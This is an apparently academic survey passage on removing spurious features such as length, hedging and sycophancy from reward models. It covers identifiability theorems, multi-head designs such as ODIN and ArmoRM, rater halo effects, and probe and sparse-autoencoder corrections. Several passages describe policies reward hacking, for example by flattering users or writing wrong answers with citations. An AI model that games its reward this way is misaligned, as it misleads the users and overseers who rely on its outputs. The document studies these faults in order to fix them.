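Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of theory to reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They start from a *surrogate*, an observed stand-in for a spurious feature, such as response length or the presence of a certain phrase. They call the factors that depend on the surrogate spurious and all the others bias-free. They aim to recover the bias-free factors as a block and train the reward model on that block alone.

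This definition sorts factors by their relation to the surrogate, not by whether anyone values them. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, thoroughness depends on length and is removed along with the spurious factors. Sycophancy stays in the bias-free block if it is unrelated to length, so the reward model can still reward it.

The first theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that the surrogate strongly affects the spurious factors, meaning that the probability of any event not determined by the bias-free factors alone must differ between at least two values of the surrogate. Under this assumption, any model that fits the data and keeps its bias-free block independent of the surrogate recovers the true bias-free block, up to an invertible transformation. The theorem allows the factors to influence one another, and they write that two values of the surrogate are enough.

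The assumption is much harder to satisfy than that suggests. Let the surrogate be an instruction to be brief or to be detailed. Suppose length, on some scale, has a normal distribution with variance 1, and a mean of 0 under the first instruction and 1 under the second. Correctness q is independent of both length ℓ and the instruction. The event that ℓ lies between 0 and 1 has a probability of 34% under either instruction, so the assumption fails. The conclusion fails too. A model could replace correctness with

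q′ = q + (ℓ − 0.5)²

The length distributions under the two instructions are mirror images around 0.5, so the squared term has the same distribution under both, and q′ is independent of the instruction. The pair (q′, ℓ) also determines (q, ℓ), so no information is lost. q′ therefore meets the theorem's criteria for a bias-free factor, but a reward that rises with q′ favours answers for being unusually long or short.

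A third instruction with a mean length of 2 would expose this particular substitute. But when the spurious factors vary continuously, some troublesome event exists for any finite number of instructions. A model can also rotate two bias-free factors, such as correctness and clarity, by an angle that grows with length if each factor is normally distributed and independent of length. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every length, so no instruction about length can reveal the rotation.

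Matched pairs avoid this weakness. Two answers that are equally correct but differ in length have the same q and usually different values of q′, so pairs known to share the valued factors would reveal the substitute. Shu and colleagues guarantee consistency for this kind of data. It requires more of the developer, who has to know that an edit did not change an answer's quality.

A network may still find the right block in practice, because the wrong ones are contrived. Ng and colleagues ran a simulation with two values of the surrogate, in which the true and learned blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

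They also tested the method on questions where the user suggests an answer. In training, they put "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the preferred responses to users who were right, and before 20% of the rejected responses to users who were wrong. They then varied these rates in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model picked the better response 63% of the time, compared with 47% for a standard reward model, 54% for one with an explicit penalty for depending on the phrase, and 49% for random scores. The improvement is clear, but the fault was a fixed sentence that the experimenters had inserted and could mark in every response, whereas agreement with a mistake has no such marker.

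### Annotators with different biases

Ng and colleagues' second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of a surrogate. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors plus noise. The factors that every annotator uses are then identifiable as a block. As a corollary, this block contains exactly the valued factors when every annotator uses all of them and no spurious factor influences every annotator.

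Suppose three annotators have these rewards:

| Annotator | Reward |
|---|---|
| First | 2q + s + 0.5L |
| Second | q + s |
| Third | 3q + 0.5L |

Only correctness appears in all three, so the theorem recovers q and leaves out both sycophancy and length. If the third annotator's reward is instead 3q + 2s, the annotators still disagree about length and about how much sycophancy is worth, and their weights are still linearly independent, as the theorem requires. But the shared block now contains both correctness and sycophancy, because a spurious factor that all annotators use is indistinguishable from a valued one, as Ng and colleagues point out.

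The shared block can also exclude a factor it should include. If a fourth annotator never checks whether answers are correct, correctness drops out. Adding annotators makes it less likely that they all share a given bias, but more likely that at least one ignores a factor that matters. Developers use shared training and instructions to make annotators more consistent, but these can also make their biases more alike.

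The theorem requires more information than ordinary preference data contain. It assumes that each annotator's reward is observed as a number, not as a choice between two responses. There must be at least as many annotators as hidden factors, and the annotators' weights must vary freely. The learning procedure in the proof must also keep both each annotator's list of factors and the list of shared factors no longer than the true lists. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the version with a surrogate, so the version with several annotators remains untested.

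### Environments that the training never sees

Yang and colleagues, whose method recodes the hidden state in two parts and computes the reward from only the first, also give an identifiability theorem. It applies to data from several *environments*, which differ only in the spurious factors. One environment might contain mostly long answers and another mostly short ones, with the same relation between quality and reward in both. Under the theorem, the first part recovers the valued factors as a block if it has the same distribution in every environment and contains everything relevant to the reward. The theorem relies on nearly the same assumption about events as Ng and colleagues' first theorem, so two environments are not enough for it either.

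The training procedure, CausalRM, does not use environments. Its only input is an ordinary preference dataset, and no term in its loss compares one group of responses with another, so nothing in the procedure ensures the invariance that the theorem assumes. Yang and colleagues suggest controlled changes across environments for future work.

The adversarial term removes anything that predicts the labellers' choices from the second part, which may even push biases into the first part, where they can affect the reward. If labellers favour long answers, for example, length has to leave the second part. Because another term trains the two parts together to reconstruct the hidden state, length then tends to move into the first part. A further penalty limits how much information the first part holds, but it favours dropping whatever helps least in predicting choices. A bias that most labellers share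 helps a good deal, so the penalty probably won't remove it.

CausalRM nevertheless outperformed a standard reward model in these tests. On mathematics problems from new sources, it picked the better solution 85.6% of the time, against 83.0% for the standard model. On dialogue from new sources, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Policies trained on its mathematics rewards correctly answered 74.0% of problems of familiar kinds, compared with 67.8% for the standard model and 72.5% for the best alternative. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one, while leaving the rest of the solution unchanged, lowered the score from CausalRM in 86.1% of cases and from the standard model in 65.0%.

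CausalRM was also less sensitive than the standard model to the two spurious features the researchers tested. Its average score for mathematics solutions barely changed with their length. In the second test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, this change lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 points compared with training on clean data, and the standard model's by 11.4 points. The phrase is a stock opening, so the test provides little evidence about whether CausalRM would avoid rewarding agreement with a user's false belief.

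Without the adversarial term, CausalRM's accuracy on the phrase test fell from 70.6% to 67.3%. Without the penalties on how much information its two parts hold, it fell to 46.0%. The penalties therefore seem to contribute more to accuracy than the adversarial term does, and neither depends on the environments in the theorem. The results are evidence that CausalRM is a better reward model than its competitors, but not that its first part contains only valued factors.

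### From a block to single faults

These theorems for reward models establish *block identifiability*, which means that the valued factors can be recovered as a group. A learned block for correctness and clarity may therefore contain their sum and difference instead of each one separately. The theorems do not cover separating the faults from one another. Ng and colleagues say that their reward model does not need the spurious factors and that identifying them would take stronger assumptions.

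A developer who only wants to discard all the faults together needs only the block. A developer who suspects that a reward mixes padding with sycophancy, and wants to know how much each contributes, needs more information, because the theorem puts both in the same discarded group. Under an earlier theorem that Ng and colleagues cite, recovering n spurious factors one by one requires at least 2n + 1 values of the surrogate, which is five for two faults and 21 for ten.

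How the values differ matters as much as how many there are. Suppose padding and sycophancy are hidden, normally distributed, and independent under any one system prompt. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, as before. The covariance of the two turned coordinates is half the difference between the variances of the two faults, and the analyst can reject the turned axes whenever it is not zero:

| System prompt | Variance of padding | Variance of sycophancy | Covariance of turned coordinates |
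|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both faults higher on average | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both faults more variable | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Padding more variable | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sycophancy more variable | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |

The first three system prompts leave the turned axes as plausible as the true ones, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not help. Khemakhem and colleagues prove in general that if the factors are normal and only their means change, a rotation always remains possible. This is a problem because the obvious experiment is to use a system prompt that makes a chatbot flatter more on average. A developer who also knows that the prompt shifts only sycophancy can still reject the turned axes, since both turned coordinates would shift, but the theorem does not assume that knowledge.

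If responses depend linearly on the two faults, the ordinary system prompt and the one that makes padding more variable are enough, because any rotation other than a quarter turn produces a covariance that the true factors don't have. For a nonlinear function, Khemakhem and colleagues' condition requires three settings if only the variances change. The ordinary prompt and the last two in the table satisfy it. If the means also change, it requires five settings for two faults, as in the 2n + 1 rule.

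To make padding more variable, a developer could ask the chatbot for different amounts of it while leaving the instructions about agreement alone. This would also show which factor is which, because the coordinate that varies more under this prompt must be padding. But the developer would then already have a rough label for padding (the amount requested) and could use it in a regression. The theorems are most useful when the variation comes from circumstances that nobody designed, such as differences between topics or groups of users, but that is also when it is hardest to check that the faults are independent within each topic or group.

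The count also has to include every hidden factor that varies, not just the two faults of interest. Answers also differ in correctness, tone and formatting. With ten factors in all, the general theorem would need 21 suitably different settings.

Edited pairs offer another way to separate padding from sycophancy. If correctness, padding and sycophancy were the only factors, three sets of pairs, each changing one factor, would separate all three by Shu and colleagues' rules. The factors could be correlated and would not need to be normally distributed.

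Once each fault has its own coordinate, the developer can regress the reward on the coordinates as if they were measurements. If the reward is a sum of separate effects, each fault's contribution is then unique up to a constant, whatever the scale of its coordinate. But if flattery raises the reward only in long answers, even perfect recovery of both factors doesn't determine how to divide their joint effect between flattery and length.

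## Do reward models with separately named scores measure separate things?

Some reward models give each response several scores, with names such as correctness, safety or length, and then combine them. Each score comes from its own final layer, called a *head*. A developer can train each head on ratings of one property, but whether the head measures only what its name suggests depends on the ratings and on the network that all the heads share.

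### Splitting length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) is an early design with two heads, one for quality and one for length. It learns from ordinary choices between responses, plus the length of each response. The training loss has three parts. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores, r_Q + r_L. The second is

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

where L is the number of tokens in a response. It is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The third part, |w_Q · w_L|, is zero when the weight vectors of the two heads are perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

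The paper assumes that every head but one has its own supervision, citing Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result. The quality head has none of its own, so it receives whatever besides length predicts labellers' choices. If labellers like flattery, the "quality" score will include it.

On held-out human choices, the rank correlation between score and response length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality head. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies that gave responses of similar length, and they preferred those trained with ODIN.

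The quality head agreed with labellers on 82.4% of the pairs in which they chose the longer response, but on only 45.4% of those in which they chose the shorter one. Labellers chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, which implies that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73%. That is more often than labellers chose it, but less often than the ordinary reward model scored it higher (78%).

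A score can have no correlation with length overall and still favour longer answers to every prompt:

| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1 |
| Factual question | 200 | 2 |
| Essay request | 500 | 0.75 |
| Essay request | 600 | 1.75 |

The longer answer wins by 1 point both times, yet the correlation across the four responses is zero. Because the constant c(x) is free, a network can reduce the correlation by lowering all its scores for prompts that attract long answers. This may explain ODIN's results. Subtracting each prompt's averages first, as in the regressions, would prevent the network from reducing the correlation this way.

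Removing length altogether also has a cost, because some questions call for long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep both heads and add a third that reads only the prompt. It outputs a weight g(x), and the reward becomes

r_Q + g(x) × r_L

On a dataset of answers to questions, this model agreed with labellers on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model and 57.9% for ODIN. The policy trained on it wrote responses 13% shorter than the policy trained on the ordinary reward, and 11% longer than the policy trained with ODIN. GPT-4o preferred this policy's responses to the ordinary policy's 37% of the time and rated them worse 28% of the time. It preferred the ODIN policy's responses to the ordinary policy's 28% of the time and rated them worse 31% of the time.

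However, the weight g(x) is learned from the same labellers' choices as the rest of the reward model, so it restores the reward for length wherever labellers favoured long answers, whether because those answers were more useful or because the labellers were in a hurry.

### Nineteen scores and a verbosity correction

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads that score a response on qualities including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers froze the network of a trained Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets by linear regression. A second, small network takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so safety can count for more when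 a user asks for something dangerous than when they ask for help with algebra.

The researchers hoped that people could read such a reward. If a score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer would see the bias and could correct it. But most of the heads turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. As the weights can't be negative, the weighted sum would have inherited this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each score r_i with

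r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

and choose λ_i so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset.

This correction may not hold for responses outside the reference data. Suppose the helpfulness score rises by 0.8 for each point of verbosity in the reference data, so λ is 0.8. A policy might later write long answers that are mostly padding, for which the helpfulness score rises by only 0.3 per point of verbosity. The adjusted score, still labelled "helpfulness", then falls by 0.5 for each point of verbosity.

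The small network that sets the weights learns them from overall choices. If two heads' scores nearly always rise and fall together, those choices hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. This is the same problem as in regression with correlated faults. A statement such as "40% from helpfulness" is only as reliable as that division.

The design predicted choices well. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, while the reward model that supplied its network scored 83.6. But RewardBench tests only the combined score, not the 19 separate scores that make it up.

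### When the theory needs the heads to agree

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train an overall head on choices and several attribute heads on ratings. Unlike in ArmoRM, the shared network learns from the choices and ratings at the same time. Training minimises the sum of the overall head's Bradley-Terry loss and the attribute heads' squared error.

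Both kinds of head predicted choices better when trained together than separately. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller of two training sets, joint training raised the RewardBench score from 68.5 to 77.8 for the overall head and from 66.0 to 79.9 for the average attribute score. A larger version matched ArmoRM on this benchmark using about 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used 585,000.

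The accompanying theorem states that, once training has converged,

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

for every response. The constant c is positive only if the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall score. This is a reasonable assumption, because better answers usually are better in several ways. If the attributes had nothing to do with overall preference, c would be zero and the overall score would guarantee nothing about them.

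This correlation makes the attribute scores less useful for diagnosis. The bound applies to the heads' scores rather than the true attributes, and it includes responses that the overall head wrongly scores highly. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a wrong but flattering answer with an overall score of 4 must have an average attribute score of at least 1.8. A developer who checks the attribute scores to see whether the 4 was deserved will find a fairly high average whether or not it was. One attribute could still be low, since the bound covers only the average. The bound can also become too loose to matter, because ε grows when some of the network's features are nearly redundant.

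The 14-point benchmark gain shows that the average of the attribute scores became better at predicting overall preference, but it doesn't show what each head measures. The correctness head could have become better at judging correctness, or all the attribute heads could have come to measure something closer to overall preference.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and graded the policies with a larger reward model in place of people. The grade kept rising for policies trained with the joint model but fell for the policy trained with ODIN, which suggests that handling length alone did not prevent reward hacking. Training on the overall head alone worked about as well as training on the average of all the heads, as one would expect if the heads carry much the same information.

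### How ratings acquire the wrong meaning

People who rate several aspects of something often let their overall impression affect every rating, which is called the *halo effect*. Suppose raters should judge only correctness, q, but report q + 0.5g, where g is their overall impression. If they enjoy flattery, so that g = q + s, where s is sycophancy, their ratings equal 1.5q + 0.5s. A head labelled "correctness" that predicts these ratings perfectly will also reward sycophancy.

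AI judges, which supply many of the ratings that developers use, show the effect too. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models rated business models described as having the backing of a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person. The backer's fame shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, although it has no bearing on a business model's quality.

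Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in essay marking. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, and measured the correlation between what remained of the five marks. The average correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. In a test of six cheaper models, asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved it, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

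There is no good evidence that AI judges show more halo than people do. On two sets of English essays that two trained people had also marked, no model showed more halo than the person who showed more of it. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved because the measure depends on how it is calculated. The same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one calculation and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

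*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' writing, shows how little a named rating may add. A rater's single overall mark had a correlation of 0.763 with reference scores for complexity, while the same rater's complexity marks had a correlation of 0.737. The overall mark also had the higher correlation for the other two aspects. The cause could be a halo effect, where a rater's general impression influences the mark for each aspect, or the aspects may really go together.

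People can sometimes judge specific qualities separately from overall quality. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people all agreed that response A was more cautiously worded and response B more direct, but split two to five on which was better overall. Raters can see caution and directness in the wording, but correctness is harder to see, so their overall impression has more room to influence how they rate it.

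### How heads go wrong with good ratings

Accurate ratings would not guarantee separate scores, because all the heads read the same hidden state. If two heads have weight vectors w1 and w2, the covariance between their scores is

w1ᵀ Σ w2

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. Suppose one head reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second. Their weight vectors are perpendicular, as ODIN's third loss term demands. But if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6, so do the two scores.

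ArmoRM's network learned to predict overall preference before the attribute heads were added. It may have kept little information about properties that rarely affect which response is preferred, and the heads can't recover information the network has lost.

A head can also predict its label from something that correlates with the named property. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are correct, and 85% of the correct answers but only 15% of the wrong ones cite a source. A "correctness" head that only detects citations will match the labels 85% of the time. But it will also give a high score to any wrong answer with a citation, and a policy can easily learn to write such answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scorers blind to the property could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Agreement with labels is therefore weak evidence that a head measures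 the named property.

### What tests of the separate scores have found

A direct test would be to edit one property of a response at a time and record which scores change. No published study appears to have done this for all 19 of ArmoRM's heads, or to include a good head-by-head test of a similar model.

The nearest substitute comes from Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models. Nadaf compared the hidden-state directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, and from 0.53 to 0.92 in a Skywork reward model with a single score. No pair was close to perpendicular in either model, and at least one pair in ArmoRM was almost identical.

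ArmoRM did look more specialised in which network components contributed to its reward. For each property, Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the reward on that property's test pairs. The overlap between these lists, where 1 means identical, was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 in the Skywork model. However, a component's contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf altered that component. The cosines also don't measure how far ArmoRM's named scores overlap, because the four directions are not the model's own heads.

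There is more evidence on rubric rewards, in which an AI judge checks a response against a list of written criteria and the developer trains on the weighted total. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between five criteria across 210 attempts by AI agents. The lowest was 0.45, between factual integrity and presentation. If every pair correlates at least this strongly, one common factor can account for at least (1 + 4 × 0.45) / 5 = 56% of the variance in the five standardised scores.

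Some of this may be real, since an agent that gets its facts right may also present them well. The study found that each criterion still added information to the decision on whether to accept the work. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) controlled for shared quality by fitting an overall quality level to each response, then tested whether the verdicts on different criteria still depended on one another. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that remained redundant was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance.

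Redundant criteria change the reward even if the judge applies each one perfectly. *ARCO* (2026), which uses a language model to write the criteria, shows an example in which seven differently worded criteria all score the same theme. If four of seven equally weighted criteria reward a confident tone, that tone accounts for 57% of the total weight, though each criterion has only 14%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends removing duplicates and reducing the weights of criteria that remain highly correlated.

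Correlation alone, however, is a poor reason to delete a criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests asking whether removing the criterion would change what the rubric evaluates or only how it allocates points. Whether code compiles and whether it passes its tests are different checks, but their verdicts will be correlated because code has to compile before it can pass.

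### Directions without names

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain many scores without any attribute ratings. For each pair of responses, they subtract the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

z = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is used as a head. The researchers computed the directions from 550,000 pairs and kept the first 100. To adapt the reward to a user, they give more weight to the heads that best predict a few of that user's choices.

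Weighting principal components using five example choices for each kind of preference raised a small reward model's accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0% on five kinds, including humour and scientific rigour. But weighting 100 random directions in the same way reached 84.8%. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore required only many directions and a few examples from the user, not principal components.

The labellers' choices have little influence on the directions, because the analysis uses the average of zzᵀ. If a labeller had picked the other response, z would become −z and zzᵀ would be the same. Labels affect the result only when the analyst subtracts the average difference first, or when the hidden states come from a network already trained on preferences. The leading directions are those in which paired responses differ most, and labellers may not care about those differences.

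Luo and colleagues connect their method to Bradley-Terry training with an approximation that assumes the differences average to zero. But under that assumption, the best linear Bradley-Terry reward scores every response the same, so the argument gives little reason to expect the directions to match preferences.

Nor do separate behaviours have to lie along perpendicular directions. Suppose padding and sycophancy vary independently and by equal amounts, but the network represents them along directions with a cosine of 0.6. Principal component analysis then returns their sum and difference:

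| Head | Effect of one unit of padding | Effect of one unit of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The earlier example of faults that occur together gave the same two mixtures, but here the faults are unrelated and the mixing comes entirely from how the network stores them. Nadaf's cosines suggest that such overlap is common, at least in the two models tested.

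In Luo and colleagues' experiments, one head did best on both user-friendliness and humour, and another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. They did not examine every head by hand, and they warn that the method does not control what a head means.

### When an impure score is still useful

A developer can benefit from a score that mixes two properties. Let the reward be 2q + s, which values correctness twice as much as sycophancy. Suppose a head trained to detect sycophancy outputs 0.8s + 0.2q, because it also reacts to correct answers that agree with a user who is right. Subtracting it from the reward leaves

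1.8q + 0.2s

Correctness now has nine times as much weight as sycophancy. The head measures more than one thing, but the correction removes most of the fault, with a small drawback.

The same correction makes the reward worse if the head is less pure. If the head outputs 0.2s + 0.8q, the remaining reward is 1.2q + 0.8s, so correctness counts 1.5 times as much as sycophancy, down from twice as much in the original reward. In this example, subtracting a head helps as long as it responds to correctness less than twice as strongly as to sycophancy. An impure measure of sycophancy can therefore still be useful, but the developer needs to know roughly how impure it is, and can't learn that from the head's name or its accuracy on overall choices.

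## Can the parts be found inside a trained reward model?

A developer can also look for a fault inside a reward model that outputs only one score. If the network represents hedging or padding along some direction in its hidden state, the developer can find that direction and delete it without retraining.

### Deleting a direction

Fein and colleagues do this by subtracting averages, as in their hedging example. With h for the hidden state at a response's last token, the direction is

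p = (average of h with the property − average of h without it), scaled to length 1

To delete the direction, they replace every hidden state with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h is how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component is deleted. With α = 1, none of it remains. If w denotes the last layer's weights, the deletion lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p). It therefore works like subtracting the output of a head that measures the property, and p·h can be just as impure a measure.

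Suppose the hidden state is qc + Lp, where q is correctness, L is length, and the directions c and p have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose also that the score is 2q + 0.5L. Deleting p removes length completely, but it also lowers the weight on correctness from 2 to 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.7, because c has a component of 0.6 along p.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test the effect of length, they compared wrong solutions to school maths problems with correct ones that were either concise or padded to about 480 words. The older model scored the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. For example, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell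 from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training that overcorrected for a preference for length.

Deleting the length direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The older model's accuracy on padded solutions fell to 46.6%, because it had no ability at the task beyond favouring longer solutions.

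On RewardBench 2, a successor to the RewardBench test, however, the newer models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt may account for part of them.

To test uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. After deletion, the opening changed no model's average accuracy by more than four points. On questions they could judge, the models still tended to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, as they should.

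The direction for stated confidence was harder to delete safely. In one Skywork model, full deletion raised the correlation between the confidence the model preferred and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full deletion cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength deletion left it at 0.35. The direction apparently held useful information as well as bias.

All five models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. On one test, deletion reduced the older model's spread in accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it often had little effect on the newer models' spread.

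Deleting the directions for length, uncertainty, position and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When a reward model had to pick the best of 64 responses to a maths problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Training a policy against the corrected reward is a harder test than picking among finished responses.

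### Entangled, or badly probed?

Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as biases that a linear correction can address. They classify sycophancy and model style as harder to correct this way, because the network has entangled them with useful signals. Model style here means that a response's score rises or falls with how typical the response is of a particular language model. The correlations between score and typicality averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, with a maximum of 0.37.

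On questions that the reward models judged correctly when the user gave no opinion, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. To find a direction for this sycophancy, the researchers compared answers that agreed with a user's suggestion to answers that did not, so the direction represents agreement whether the user is right or wrong.

Deleting it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test set, but also reduced agreement with correct suggestions in 18. In the worst case, the AllenAI model's agreement with correct suggestions on maths questions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while its agreement with wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

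The loss of helpful agreement is weak evidence of entanglement, because even a perfect probe would have caused it. The test counts agreement as helpful on questions that the reward model gets wrong without the user's opinion, so removing the opinion's influence would bring back the wrong answer.

After the deletion, the reward models still wrongly agreed with the user at rates from 11% to 89%. These rates were measured on questions that the models get right by themselves, so deleting all influence of the user's opinion should have brought them close to zero. The probe had missed much of what makes these models side with the user, either because several directions are involved or because the estimate of one direction was poor.

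Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell groups of responses apart from their hidden states, before and after deleting one direction from those states. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the AllenAI model, the AUC for distinguishing padded from concise solutions fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so the deleted direction had held nearly all the linear information about length.

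For sycophancy, the classifier instead had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. Its AUC was 0.49 to 0.61 in four models and 0.77 in the fifth. This supports the claim of resistance better than the deletion experiment does. The score is a linear function of the hidden state, so if no linear function can separate the two kinds of agreement, changing the last layer's weights can't make the model consistently score one above the other.

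But the test covers only the final layer. An earlier layer might keep the distinction, or the final layer might store it in a form that a linear classifier misses. The classifier also had to work across many questions, which is harder than telling a right answer from a wrong one within a single question.

The evidence on style is weaker. The AUC started between 0.66 and 0.85, and one deletion reduced it to between 0.53 and 0.62. Style looks about as simple as length by this test, though its signal is weaker.

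### From a sum for the hidden state to a sum for the score

A probe requires someone to name the property first. A *sparse autoencoder* finds its own list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h = constant + z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zMdM + e

Each d is a direction from the dictionary. Each z is the strength of that direction's *feature* in this response. It is never negative, and it is zero for most features. The error e is the part of the hidden state that the sum does not reproduce. Training makes the errors small while keeping the number of active features low. The common *TopK* design limits that number by keeping only the k strongest features in each hidden state.

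If the last layer is linear, this sum carries over to the score:

r = constant + z1(w·d1) + z2(w·d2) + … + zM(w·dM) + w·e

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the last layer's weights are 0.5 and 1. A long, flattering answer has the hidden state (4, 3.2), so its score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3.2 = 5.2. The dictionary has a length feature with direction (1, 0) and a flattery feature with direction (0, 1), and the autoencoder gives them strengths of 4 and 3. Length then contributes 2 points and flattery contributes 3. The remaining 0.2 comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

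A small error can change the score more than a large one, because only the part of an error that lies along the last layer's weights affects the score. An error of (1, −0.5) would be more than five times as large as the error of (0, 0.2) in this example, but it would contribute 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.

### Three systems that use sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the error term by changing the reward model. Their design, SARM, trains an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model and discards all the layers above it. A new last layer then computes the score directly from the features:

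r = z1w1 + z2w2 + … + zMwM

Training used about 80,000 preference pairs and updated the lower layers and the new weights, while the autoencoder's encoder stayed frozen. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, with at most 192 of them active at once. With only 4.3 billion parameters, it scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3. So making the reward a readable sum does not have to make a reward model less accurate.

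GPT-4o named the features from passages that activate them. One feature, "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but its sample passages include a stock closing line inviting further questions. Another, "Derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight and responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar. A developer who relied on the names would misread part of the score.

The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for safe responses to dangerous prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of other scores hardly changed. Under the formula, changing the weight affects scores only where the feature is active, so the result is evidence that this feature is active mainly on safe responses.

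In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use features to examine the training data instead of splitting the score. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features at three-quarters of the network's depth. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between chosen and rejected responses, and GPT-4o gave 32 of the top-ranked ones the maximum rating for relevance to safety. They then used these 32 to rank the training pairs by how strongly each favoured safe behaviour.

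To test the ranking, they reversed the labels of the top 5% of pairs and retrained the reward model:

| Choice of pairs to reverse | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

These are results for the smaller model on RewardBench. The pairs selected using the features mattered for safety but very little for ordinary chat. In the opposite experiment, removing the bottom 4% of pairs raised the safety score to 94.2. A developer can therefore use such features to find which data teach a particular preference. But the experiments don't show that the original reward model computed its scores from these features, and a simple text classifier for unsafe content might have found many of the same pairs.

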